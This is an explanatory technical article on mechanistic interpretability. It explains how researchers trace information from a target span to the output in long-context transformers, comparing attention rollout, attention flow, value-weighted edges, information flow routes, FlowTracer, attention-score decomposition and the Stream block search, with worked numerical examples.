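# Tracing information flow through attention paths to explain successful and failed retrieval in long-context transformers

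## What does it mean to trace information from a target span to the output?

A large language model can answer a question using one sentence in a text of many thousands of words. Tracing information flow means reconstructing the route by which the content of that sentence, the target span, reached the part of the model where the answer formed. Researchers do this to find out why a model retrieved a fact on one occasion and missed it on another. The work is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what a trained neural network computes by examining its internal parts. *Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) traces routes from a target span to the answer with a method built for contexts so long that storing every attention pattern would take terabytes of memory.

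### Tokens, layers and attention heads

Most current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and each part computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them.

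The running vector at each token position is called that position's residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and keeps whatever a layer adds available to later layers unless one of them removes it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position, called the output position, into a score for every token in its vocabulary and picks the next token from those scores. A fact on page three of a document can therefore influence the next token only if some information about it has reached that vector.

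The attention part of a layer consists of several heads that run side by side. For every position, a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all positions, and d is the length of a single query or key. The dot product of a query with a key gives a raw score for that pair of positions. Dividing by √d keeps the scores of long vectors from growing too large, and the softmax turns each row of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. These shares are the attention weights. Scaled scores of 4, 1 and 1 become weights of about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, so a modest lead in score gives one position nearly everything. The head adds up the values in these proportions, and an output matrix translates the mixture into a vector that the model adds to the residual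 stream. A mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which leaves each position able to gather only from itself and from what came before it.

Queries and keys determine which tokens a head attends to, and values and the output matrix determine what information it moves from them. Elhage and colleagues stress that these are separable. In some models, they observed heads that copy a mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words. Such a head could have the same attention weights as one that copies the word itself.

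Apart from attention, every part of a standard transformer works on one position at a time. Vaswani and colleagues apply the feed-forward network "to each position separately and identically", and the same holds for normalization and for the final conversion into scores. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, base their search for routes on this fact. If information turns up at a position where it did not originate, an attention head must have moved it there. This rule covers only a single pass through the model. Information can also move between passes, because each token the model writes becomes part of its input. The rule also fails for hybrid models, which interleave attention with recurrent layers that pass a state along the text. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*, found that recurrent layers in such models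 carry part of the information, which a trace of attention alone would miss.

Feed-forward layers cannot move information between positions, but they can change the information that attention has moved. The vector entering a feed-forward network blends contributions from many positions, and the network's nonlinear function can amplify some and shrink others. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, measured this by ranking the contributions of all token pairs before and after each component. On a scale where 0 means an unchanged ranking, the feed-forward networks shifted it by an average of 0.21 per layer in BERT and 0.15 in GPT-2, and layer normalization shifted it by 0.27 and 0.38. These are small, old models reading short texts, so the figures may not apply to long-context models, but the mechanism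 does. This matters for Rosser and colleagues, who analyze only attention paths and leave feed-forward components to future work, because such an analysis can identify the right positions but be wrong about how much each one contributed.

### Tests with a known target

Tracing retrieval requires a text in which the answer's location is known in advance, which the needle-in-a-haystack test provides. *Needle In A Haystack* (Greg Kamradt, 2023) is code that inserts a statement, the needle, into a long text, asks the model to retrieve it, and repeats this over a grid of context lengths and insertion depths. Depth is the needle's position in the document, as a percentage from the top. *LLM Context Length Testing*, the slides with the first results, covers GPT-4 at 15 depths and 15 lengths of up to 128,000 tokens, and Claude 2.1 at 35 depths and 35 lengths of up to 200,000 tokens. GPT-4 graded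 the answers in the Claude run. In the longer contexts, the GPT-4 of late 2023 began to miss needles placed between 10% and 50% depth.

Tracing requires a needle, or target span, containing information the model doesn't already know. Otherwise, the model might answer correctly without using the span, leaving no information flow from it to trace. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used needles such as a statement that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. They kept each needle unrelated to the surrounding text and inspected the model's output by hand to confirm that it could not answer from memory. They ran about 600 such tests per model, over 20 text lengths and 10 needle depths, to identify retrieval heads, the attention heads that attend to the target span while the model copies from it.

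Rosser and colleagues took their retrieval prompts from *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with more regular needles. Each needle is a fixed sentence with a key and a value filled in, for example that the special magic number for "long-context" is 12345, and a question about the key comes at the end of the text. Keys and values can be words, seven-digit numbers or 32-digit identifiers. The haystack can be Paul Graham's essays or a few dull sentences about grass and sky, repeated. Harder versions add needles with other keys as distractors, give one key several values, or use a question about several keys at once. In the hardest, the haystack consists entirely of distractor needles. According to *Draft-based Approximate Inference for LLMs* (2025), eight of the 13 tasks are needle tasks, and the rest cover aggregation (two), question answering (two) and tracing variable assignments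 (one).

Hsieh and colleagues generated 500 examples per task at each of six lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. They also append the opening words of an answer to the prompt, so that the model goes straight to the value instead of refusing or explaining, and they count the answer as correct if the value appears in it. For a tracer this fixes the output position conveniently: it is the last token of that prepared opening. (If the number takes up several tokens, each later one has an output position of its own.)

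*Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports RULER runs at 4,096, 16,384 and 32,768 tokens. It notes that when a prompt exceeds a model's window and is truncated, the needle may remain in the text that is kept, and the model then gets credit for retrieval at a context length it did not process.

The plain single-needle test has become easy for models. Hsieh and colleagues found nearly perfect scores on it in 2024, although only half of their 17 models performed adequately at 32,000 tokens across the full set of tasks. Chroma's *Context Rot* also treats near-perfect needle scores as the norm and warns against reading them as evidence of uniform skill with long texts. Because models now rarely fail the plain test on their own, researchers who want to study failure can use harder tasks or damage a working model. The score also doesn't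 show how a model found the value, since two quite different paths could produce the same score.

### Direct and relayed routes

Suppose the target span is at position 12 of a prompt and the output position is 100. In the simplest case, an attention head at position 100 attends strongly to position 12 and copies its content. This transfer is an edge, and the path from target to output has only one.

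Information can also reach the output indirectly, through two layers. In an early layer, a head at position 40 reads position 12, which is in the target span, and adds the result to the residual stream at position 40. In a later layer, a head at position 100, the output position, reads position 40. Position 40 is then a relay position, and the answer can depend on the target span even though the output position never attended to it. The second read must happen in a later layer than the first because all heads in a layer read the previous layer's output.

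The algebra is short if one sets feed-forward networks and normalization aside and gives each of two layers a single head. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out such a model as a sum of paths. Let a₁ and a₂ be the attention weights in the two layers, M₁ and M₂ the products of each head's value and output matrices, and x(12) the vector that enters at the target. Among the terms that make up the final vector at position 100 are

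a₂(100,12) · x(12) · M₂

for the direct route, and

a₂(100,40) · a₁(40,12) · x(12) · M₁ · M₂

for the relayed one. With weights of 0.7 from 100 to 40 and 0.8 from 40 to 12, the relayed term has a factor of 0.56. The direct weight from 100 to 12 might be 0.01.

Attention is usually shown as a heatmap, a grid with one row for each reading position and one column for each position it reads, shaded by attention weight. In this example, the second head's heatmap has a bright cell at row 100, column 40, and almost nothing in column 12. It would look the same if position 40 had passed on only its own token. Adding the first head's heatmap shows that position 40 could have relayed content from position 12, but not whether the second head took that content, because the residual stream at 40 holds many things at once. Real models have many more paths to consider, since the number of possible head-to-head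 paths between two points grows exponentially with the number of layers between them, as Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

Some relays help the model find the answer without carrying the answer itself. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a text contains "Anna Oslo" and later mentions "Anna" again, and the model predicts "Oslo". An early layer carries information about "Anna" one step forward to the position of "Oslo", where it becomes part of the key. The later "Anna" produces a query that matches this key, and a head copies "Oslo". The answer reaches the output directly, but the head attends to the right position only because of the earlier transfer. When Cheng and colleagues disrupted that transfer in Qwen3.5-4B, a hybrid model, restoring only the key recovered 98.3% of the model's lost preference for the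 right token over a distractor. The path terms above treat the attention weights as given, so they cannot capture this kind of influence.

There is evidence for both kinds of route in working models. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) describes heads at the answer position that attend directly to several needles when a model has to count them. Swapping the internal states at the needles between a normal and a corrupted run had an effect of 47–50% in the first layer, but under 5% after layer 23 in a Qwen model and layer 18 in a Gemma model, because by then the information had left the needles. A relay would produce the same decline, so the evidence for a direct route comes from the heads. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) reports evidence for relays on a very small scale, inside single words that the model had split into several tokens. Corrupting the middle tokens weakened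 the signal that assembles the word at its last token, by up to 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words.

Gandikota and colleagues describe the most detailed relay, in a model that takes images as well as text. They showed it a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside the star. At the word "star", heads in layers 15 to 21 located the panel with the star. Heads mostly in layers 19 to 23 then moved that location to the colon just before the answer, where later heads used it to retrieve the letter directly from the image.

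### Where the model looked, what was carried, what changed the answer

A trace might answer any of three questions, and plots of attention paths seldom make clear which one. Attention weights show which positions the model attended to but not why, and the reason is sometimes all that needs explaining. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. Their earlier analysis had found only that the model answered "B" because it attended to "B". The more informative finding was that a signal marking the correct option caused certain heads to attend to it.

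What a head carries depends on its values and output matrix, so a head can attend to the expected place and still carry something unexpected. The heads at the word "star" attend to the panel that holds the letter, but they carry the panel's location rather than the letter. Gandikota and colleagues tested this by patching, which replaces internal states with those from a second run, here one with a different image and question. New queries in eight heads made the model answer for the other run's shape in 81.0% of cases, and new image keys in eight heads made it use the other image's layout in 83.1%. When they replaced the values that these heads read from the image, the answer stayed the same in 95.4% of cases, although the new values came from panels with other letters. The answer didn't change because the panel's location was the same in both images.

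A head may deliver the right content without changing the answer, either because nothing later uses the content at that position or because another head has delivered it too. Only an intervention can show whether the transfer mattered, by removing or replacing it and checking whether the output changes. When Gandikota and colleagues blocked the 16 heads that relay the location to the colon, the model kept its answer in 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when they blocked 16 random heads from the same layers. Few traces are tested this directly, and this test used a strip of panels and a one-line question, which is very different from finding a needle among 100,000 tokens.

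## How are attention edges weighted and joined into paths?

To trace a route through a transformer, a researcher has to assign a number to each edge and decide how to combine the numbers from successive layers. These choices affect which routes appear, even for the same run of the model. A small example shows this with a model that has two layers, one head per layer and three positions. N holds the needle, R is a possible relay and O is the output. Each row of the table gives one position's attention weights.

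| Reading position | Layer 1: to N | to R | to O | Layer 2: to N | to R | to O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| O | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The zeros come from the mask.

### Raw attention weights

The simplest measure of edge strength is the attention weight itself. In layer 2, O gives R a weight of 0.5 and the needle, N, only 0.1, so a heatmap of that layer makes the needle look almost irrelevant. The heatmap omits any information R received from N in layer 1, where R gave N a weight of 0.6.

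Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured how much this matters. They trained a small six-layer transformer to predict from the start of a sentence whether the coming verb is singular or plural. To find out which words the prediction depended on, they replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded the change in the probability of the correct class. They then checked whether attention weights ranked the words in the same order, using a rank correlation on which 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, close to zero in the next three, and 0.29 in the last. (Whether attention weights can explain a decision at all, even within a single layer, is a separate and long-running debate.)

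### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema's first remedy, attention rollout, follows the weights back to the input. It interprets each weight as the proportion of information that an edge transfers. The strength of a path is then the product of its edges, and the total from one position to another is the sum over all paths between them. Matrix multiplication does both at once:

Rollout = Â(L) · … · Â(2) · Â(1), where Â = ½A + ½I

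Here L is the number of layers, A is a layer's attention matrix averaged over its heads, and I is the identity matrix, which represents the residual stream. The residual stream carries each position's own vector past the attention heads. The factors of 1/2 make each row of the weighted sum add up to 1.

In the example, O's row in layer 2 becomes [0.05, 0.25, 0.7]. In layer 1, R's row becomes [0.3, 0.7, 0] and O's becomes [0.05, 0.05, 0.9]. Information can now get from N to O in three ways:

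- O reads N in layer 2, which contributes 0.05.
- R reads N in layer 1 and O reads R in layer 2, which contributes 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075.
- O reads N in layer 1 and keeps the information in its residual stream, which contributes 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035.

N's share at O is therefore 0.16, and nearly half of it comes through R.

The result depends heavily on how one treats the residual stream. Multiplying the unmodified tables gives N a share of 0.44, more than R (0.24) or O itself (0.32). With the correction, N has the smallest share of the three. *Structured Self-Attention Weights Encode Semantics in Sentiment Analysis* (Wu, Nguyen and Ong, 2020) describes a similar method that deliberately omits the residual stream to study attention alone. On the same model, that method would rank the needle first. There is also no reason to expect an equal split between attention and the residual stream in every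 layer. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) criticizes rollout for this assumption and cites work on BERT in which the residual stream outweighed attention.

On the verb task, rollout's correlation with the word-replacement scores reached 0.71 in the last layer, compared with 0.29 for raw attention weights. On a sentiment classifier, however, Abnar and Zuidema used a different measure of importance, based on gradients. Every correlation there was between 0.08 and 0.14, and rollout's was at most 0.05 higher than raw attention's.

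Both of these models could attend in both directions. Models that generate text have a mask that blocks attention to later tokens, and Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout will then favor early tokens. In the three-position example, suppose every position spreads its attention evenly over everything it can attend to, so that no head gives N more weight than R. Rollout still gives N a share of 0.32 at O and R only 0.24, because R takes in information from N but not the reverse. In needle tests, which vary the needle's depth, an early needle would therefore score higher than a late one even if the model used both equally well. Abnar and Zuidema recommend normalizing for the number of positions each token can attend to before applying either of their methods to such a model.

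A more general limitation is that rollout multiplies tables of weights without using the vectors. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) explicitly defines words such as "influence" and "information flow" as properties of the rollout calculation, not of how the model's internal states evolve.

### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema's other method, attention flow, treats the attention weights as edge capacities. A path can carry only as much as the edge with the smallest capacity allows, and paths that share an edge also share its capacity. The score is the largest total flow that the network could carry between two positions.

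With the same corrected weights as before, the relayed route from N to O has edges of 0.3 and 0.25, so it can carry 0.25. The two other routes can carry 0.05 each. No two of these routes share an edge, so N's total is 0.35. The same calculation gives R's own token 0.30. Attention flow therefore ranks N above R, while rollout ranks R (0.21) above N (0.16). Rollout assumes that information divides exactly in proportion to the weights, and attention flow computes the most that could get through, so neither ranking measures what the model did.

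On the verb task, attention flow reached a correlation of 0.70 by the third layer, compared with 0.51 for rollout, and the two were level by the fifth. Abnar and Zuidema conclude that the looser assumption is more reliable, though a single small model is weak evidence for that. For long contexts, running time probably decides the choice between them. Abnar and Zuidema report that rollout's running time grows with the square of the number of tokens and attention flow's with the fourth power. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens therefore multiplies the first by ten thousand and the second by a hundred million. Rollout also needs the attention weights of every layer, which is the storage problem that *Stream* addresses.

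### Adding the value vector

A head multiplies each attention weight by a vector, and both factors determine what reaches the reading position. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of a head at position i as

Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight from i to j, and f(xⱼ) is the vector at j after the head's value and output matrices have transformed it. They propose the length of the product, ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, as the strength of the edge. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives a simple case in which this reverses the order. A weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes 2.0, twice as much as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1.

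Such reversals occur in trained models, including BERT. Many of its heads give large weights to [SEP], a marker that separates two pieces of text. Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT and found that the vectors at [SEP] are short where the weights are large. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for [SEP], −0.25 for commas and periods, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. As a result, the heads collect very little from [SEP] even though they attend to it strongly. This supports an earlier suggestion that a head attends to [SEP] when there is nothing useful to collect. BERT also seems to reduce the contribution of common words by shortening their vectors. Rarer words had longer vectors (length correlated at 0.75 with frequency rank), but attention weight was almost unrelated to frequency (0.06).

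Suppose that, in layer 1 of the example, the transformed vector at N is a tenth as long as every other vector. R's attention to N is still 0.6, so a heatmap would look the same. But R now receives 0.03 from N and 0.7 from itself. Rescaling R's row to add up to 1 reduces the edge from N to R from 0.3 to 0.041. Rescaling O's row in the same way changes the routes as follows.

| Route from N to O | Rollout | With a short vector at N |
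|---|---|---|
| O reads N in layer 2 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| R reads N, then O reads R | 0.075 | 0.010 |
| O reads N in layer 1 and keeps it | 0.035 | 0.004 |
| Total | 0.160 | 0.064 |

The relayed route, previously the strongest, now has a fifth of the strength of the direct read in layer 2. O's early read also weakens, because with a single head every reader gets the same vector from N. With several heads per layer, the vector could be short for the head that links N to R and long for the head that links N to O.

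Length is still an imperfect measure, because a long vector may point in a direction that other vectors cancel out. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà add that a few dimensions in these models have disproportionately large values, which dominate the usual length because it squares each component. They therefore measure how close each contribution is to the sum it helps form, using the Manhattan distance, which adds up absolute differences without squaring them. They multiply the resulting tables across layers, as in rollout, and call the method ALTI. They tested it by deleting the words it ranked highest to see how far the model's confidence fell, and by keeping only those words to see whether the prediction stayed the same. ALTI did better than gradient-based methods on all three models and four datasets. The differences were small for single sentences and larger for reviews several sentences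 long, which is encouraging for long texts, but these reviews are still much shorter than a 100,000-token prompt.

These scores all cover only the attention block. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) argues that the rest of the layer also affects how information mixes, and proposes Value Zeroing, a score that also covers the feed-forward network. Another alternative is relevance propagation, which distributes the model's output score backward through every component.

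### Information flow routes

Rollout produces one number for each input token. To get a path, a researcher has to choose which edges to keep. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) uses ALTI's distance measure to score individual edges, then searches backward from the output for the important ones.

In their graph, each node is the residual stream at one position after one attention or feed-forward block, and each edge is a vector that the model adds to it. If the vectors z₁ to zₘ add up to y, then

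proximity(zⱼ, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖zⱼ − y‖₁, 0)

importance(zⱼ, y) = proximity(zⱼ, y) / Σₖ proximity(zₖ, y)

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's components. As a simple case, suppose the vector at R after layer 1 is y = (4, 4), the sum of (3, 0) from N and (1, 4) from R's own residual stream. The size of y is 8. The contribution from N is at a distance of 5 from y, so its proximity is 3. The residual stream's distance is 3 and its proximity 5. The importances are 3/8 and 5/8.

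The cut-off at zero affects the tracing of failures because the graph can omit an edge that suppresses information, for example by weakening a wrong answer. Suppose the vector from N is (−2, 0) and the residual stream is (6, 4), which again add up to (4, 4). The vector from N is now at a distance of 10 from y, more than the size of y, so its importance is 0 even though it removed a third of the first component.

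Ferrando and Voita score each head's contribution separately and add the scores of all heads that connect the same two positions. Each feed-forward network also has its own edge at each position, alongside the residual stream. Feed-forward edges tend to score higher than single heads, which Ferrando and Voita attribute to splitting the attention block into many parts while leaving the feed-forward block whole.

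The search starts from the output position after the last layer. It keeps every edge into that node whose importance exceeds a threshold, τ, then moves to the nodes at the other end of those edges and repeats the step until it reaches the input. The method requires only a single forward pass of the model before the search.

If the corrected weights of the example stand in for importance, a threshold of 0.1 keeps two edges into O in layer 2, from R (0.25) and from O itself (0.7). In layer 1, it keeps the edge from N to R (0.3) and drops the one from N to O (0.05), so the only route left from the needle is through R. With the short vector at N, the edge from N to R falls to 0.041 and the needle disappears from the graph, although it still has a total share of 0.064. Lowering the threshold to 0.04 would restore both the relayed route and the direct read in layer 2. Ferrando and Voita used thresholds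 of 0.03 and 0.04 for GPT-2 and 0.01 for the larger Llama 2.

Applying a threshold to each edge separately can hide information flow, especially when the target span is long. If a needle has 20 tokens and each contributes 0.02 to the output position, they contribute 0.4 together, but a threshold of 0.04 removes all of them. A missing path in a thresholded graph is therefore weak evidence that no information flowed, unless the path is missing at several thresholds or the researcher added up the edges from the whole span before applying the threshold.

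To check the method, Ferrando and Voita applied it to two tasks for which other researchers had already used patching to identify the relevant heads in GPT-2 small. In one, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The routes consisted largely of the known heads, but also contained several that patching had not identified and that appeared in nearly every example. These extra heads dropped out when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for sentences with three different names. This makes sense, because patching finds what differs between two prompts, while the routes include everything that contributed to a prediction, even general-purpose heads that attend to the previous token.

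The other task shows that the results depend on the comparison prompt. The model reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and has to continue with a number above 32. The original study used a contrasting prompt in which the first year ended in "01". Ferrando and Voita found that the same heads were important for both prompts, which makes sense because the model still has to choose a number above 01. When they changed the ending to "00", the heads associated with "greater than" became less important. They take this as evidence that patching is fragile. The choice of comparison also affects their own method when they use it to compare prompts. Likewise, in any plot comparing a successful retrieval with a failed one, the heads that stand out depend on which failure one chooses.

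The method is also fast. It found the circuit for the "Mary" task in 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC, an automated method based on patching. ACDC's developers published the 8-minute figure for 50 examples run on a different machine, but hardware is unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference. Information flow routes save time by skipping interventions, so they don't test whether the parts they find cause the model's behavior. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a model responsible for a task, classes them as non-causal because they rely on the similarity of vectors instead. On Llama 3.1, their scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.83 across tasks, where lower is better. According to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), the two best attribution methods on the benchmark both use gradients to estimate the effects of patching. Information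 flow routes are therefore useful for quickly finding candidates, which then need to be tested with interventions.

Because the method needs no contrasting prompt, Ferrando and Voita could also apply it to 1,000 sentences of ordinary web text. They observed that in most layers of Llama 2, attention and feed-forward blocks add almost nothing to the residual stream at the first period of a text. For later positions, this period functions much like the beginning-of-text marker. Tracing paths with raw attention could therefore wrongly identify it as an important relay.

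### FlowTracer: keeping only what reaches the answer

Many edges in an attention graph lead to positions that have no bearing on the answer. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, June 2026) addresses this with FlowTracer, which finds the tokens that connect a question to its answer in a long chain of reasoning. The method is meant to improve training by giving those tokens more weight when the model learns from its successes and errors.

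FlowTracer starts by averaging attention weights over heads and layers, which leaves one graph with a single node per token. An edge from token i to a later token k has the weight Wᵢₖ, the average attention that k pays to i. The method then works backward from the answer and computes for each token how much of its influence gets there:

h(i) = Σₖ Wᵢₖ h(k)

with h equal to 1 at the answer. Finally, it reweights each edge by the influence that lies beyond it:

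W′ᵢₖ = Wᵢₖ h(k) / h(i)

In the example, averaging the two layers gives edges of 0.4 from N to R, 0.1 from N to O and 0.3 from R to O. O is the answer, so h(O) = 1, and R's edge to O gives h(R) = 0.3. For N, the direct edge contributes 0.1 and the route through R contributes 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so h(N) = 0.22. After reweighting, 55% of the flow out of N goes through R and 45% goes directly to O. If N also had a strong edge to a token that no later token attends to, that token's h would be 0 and reweighting would remove the edge.

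The reweighted edges out of any token add up to 1, so no flow appears or disappears along the way. Dong and colleagues present this as a theorem, and it follows directly from the definition of h(i) as the sum of Wᵢₖ h(k) over all k, since dividing that sum by h(i) gives 1. Conservation of flow therefore holds whatever the model does. It is not evidence that the transformer conserves information, since a model can copy the same fact to ten positions without losing it at the first. Conservation does give a consistent way to compare tokens, which Dong and colleagues do by sending one unit of flow from the question and scoring each token by how much passes through it.

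They tested the scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with the model Qwen3-4B-Base. They masked attention to 20% of the tokens, so that those tokens could not pass information forward, and had the model generate its solution again. Masking the tokens with the highest flow changed the answer in 45.9% of cases, compared with 29.5% for random tokens and 14.9% for those with the lowest flow. The answer switched between right and wrong less often, in 14.9% of cases for the highest-flow tokens, 4.5% for random tokens and 0.5% for the lowest-flow tokens.

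This experiment intervenes on the model, and the ordering is what one would expect if the scores track something the model uses. But it tests tokens rather than paths, because masking a token blocks every path through it. The high-flow tokens are also mostly punctuation, line breaks, operators and variable names, while the low-flow tokens are mostly nouns and verbs, so the groups differ in more than flow. And the experiment has no group chosen by raw attention, so it doesn't show whether the extra steps improve on raw attention. The training results include that comparison, and the benefit is modest. With responses of up to about 1,000 tokens, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 39.4% on five math benchmarks when FlowTracer chose the tokens to emphasize, 38.6% when raw attention chose them, and 37.1% with no emphasis.

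Averaging over layers is the most questionable step for tracing retrieval, because every relay depends on the order of the layers, which averaging discards. Swapping the two layers in the example leaves the averaged graph unchanged, with 55% of the flow from N still going through R. Under rollout, however, the swap reduces the weight of the relayed route from 0.075 to 0.005, because R now reads N mostly after O has read R. In an extreme case, the averaged graph could show a path where none exists. The problem is less severe for the generated reasoning that Dong and colleagues study than for single-pass retrieval, because information from a late layer can travel further in the next pass.

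Dong and colleagues found that averaging can also hide the signal. Training worked best when they used only the middle layers and worse when they averaged all layers, presumably because the early and late layers add weights that have little to do with the task. They warn that very long contexts may produce noisier attention graphs, and suggest that contexts of 16,000, 24,000 or more tokens may need an adaptive version of the method. Their experiments stopped at 8,000 tokens, near the short end of the needle tests in RULER.

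### Explaining why a head looked where it did

All the methods so far take attention weights as given. They can show that O attended to R with a weight of 0.5, but not what about R caused the head to attend to it. Kamath and colleagues try to explain this by breaking down the attention score, the number that the softmax turns into a weight.

They first train sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite the residual stream as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary. A feature is a direction in the residual stream that tends to have a recognizable meaning, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". The score is a product of the vector at the reading position, a fixed matrix and the vector at the position it reads. If both vectors are sums of features, the product can be multiplied out:

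score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ) + bias and error terms

Here aᵢ and uᵢ are the activity and direction of feature i at the reading position, bⱼ and vⱼ are the activity and direction of feature j at the other position, and W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term belongs to one pair of features, and the terms add up to the score. For O and R, the largest term might pair a feature for "a number should come next" at O with one for "this number belongs to the key in the question" at R. If an earlier head had brought that second feature to R, we could now see that head's role. The "Anna Oslo" example involves this kind of influence.

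Kamath and colleagues also compute how much each head contributes to a link between a source feature and a target feature in the next layer. They multiply the attention weight by the activity of both features and by how strongly the head's value and output matrices map the source direction onto the target direction. This score accounts for direction, which measuring edges by length ignores, so a short vector can score high if it points in the direction the target feature responds to, and a long one can score near zero if it doesn't.

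Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to continue "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The model answers "Sally", and the heads that fetch this answer respond to the earlier "Sally" token being both a name and the name of an aunt or uncle. The researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of the 3–10% of heads most involved and left everything else about the token intact. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic aunt names. They suspect they needed to edit so many heads because other heads compensate when one stops attending. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they had to edit fewer than half as many.

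The method explains only a position's attention score, but its attention weight also depends on the scores of all competing positions. This matters more as the context grows. A position with a score of 10 gets about 96% of the attention if 1,000 other positions have a score of 0, but only 18% if 100,000 do, even though the explanation of its score is the same in both cases. Kamath and colleagues can list the terms that raise or lower the score for every position, but they have no automatic way to pick out the ones that matter. In some of their examples, parts of the residual stream that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct also blocked the trace.

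*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) explains attention scores without training an autoencoder. It uses singular value decomposition to split a head's combined query-key matrix into 64 independent pairs of directions. The score between two tokens is then a sum of 64 terms. Most of these roughly cancel out, and 20 or fewer, often only two or three, account for the score. Franco and Crovella look for earlier heads that wrote along those directions, which links the heads into a circuit in a single forward pass. They did this for GPT-2 small on 256 prompts of 14 to 20 tokens, and only where a head gave more than half its attention to one token. Far fewer heads might meet that condition in a long text, where attention may be spread over thousands of positions.

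## How can paths be found in contexts too long to store every attention pattern?

The path-finding methods described so far start from attention weights, and every head has one weight for each pair of positions. At 100,000 tokens, that makes 10 billion weights per head, or 20 GB at two bytes each. Rosser and colleagues use this figure to estimate the total for Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 34 layers of 8 heads. They report 3.84 TB, but 34 × 8 × 20 GB is 5.44 TB. Their total would be correct for 192 heads, for example 24 layers of 8.

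A researcher could save memory by storing only the weights that can differ from zero. The causal mask sets nearly half of the weights to zero, and most layers of Gemma 3 zero out many more. *The Sparse Frontier* (Nawrot, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that in five out of six layers, a position can attend only to a sliding window of 1,024 tokens. If 29 of the 34 layers work this way, the remaining weights take about 0.45 TB. That is still almost 20 times the memory of a 24 GB consumer graphics card, and models without sliding windows save less.

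The model can run without storing its attention patterns. FlashAttention, a widely used way of computing attention, works through each pattern in tiles and keeps only the running result, so its memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text. This doesn't change the output, but it leaves no pattern for a researcher to trace. Computing time still grows with the square of the length.

Finding direct routes still takes little storage. One row of weights per head records everything the output position attended to, and the rows for all 272 heads take 54 MB. In a needle test, the researcher knows the target's location and can also store the columns that record which positions attended to it, which take 1.7 GB for a 32-token target. Together, the rows and columns identify every relay position that attended directly to the target and that the output position later attended to. They leave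 out longer chains, in which one relay passes the information to another. Finding those requires the rest of the pattern, or a way to search it without storing it.

### Searching for the strongest blocks

Stream searches the pattern with an algorithm that comes from work on faster inference. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *HiP Attention*, wanted models to process long texts without computing every attention score. They assumed that each query needs only the k keys with the highest scores, since the softmax gives the others little weight. HiP, short for Hierarchically Pruned attention, finds these keys approximately with a tree search. Stream uses nearly the same search to produce a mask for each head. It works on blocks of tokens, and for each block of queries it takes these steps:

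1. It divides the key blocks into k branches of equal length.
2. It splits each branch in half.
3. It scores each half by one representative, the first block in it that the causal mask allows. The score is the highest dot product between any query in the query block and any key in the representative.
4. It keeps the k halves with the highest scores and discards the others.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until every branch is a single block.

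The result is a list of k key blocks for each query block, and each entry is an edge. Linking the lists across successive layers gives a graph that a researcher can search for paths from target to output. The block size sets the resolution, and Rosser and colleagues suggest 32 tokens for roughly a sentence and 128 for a paragraph.

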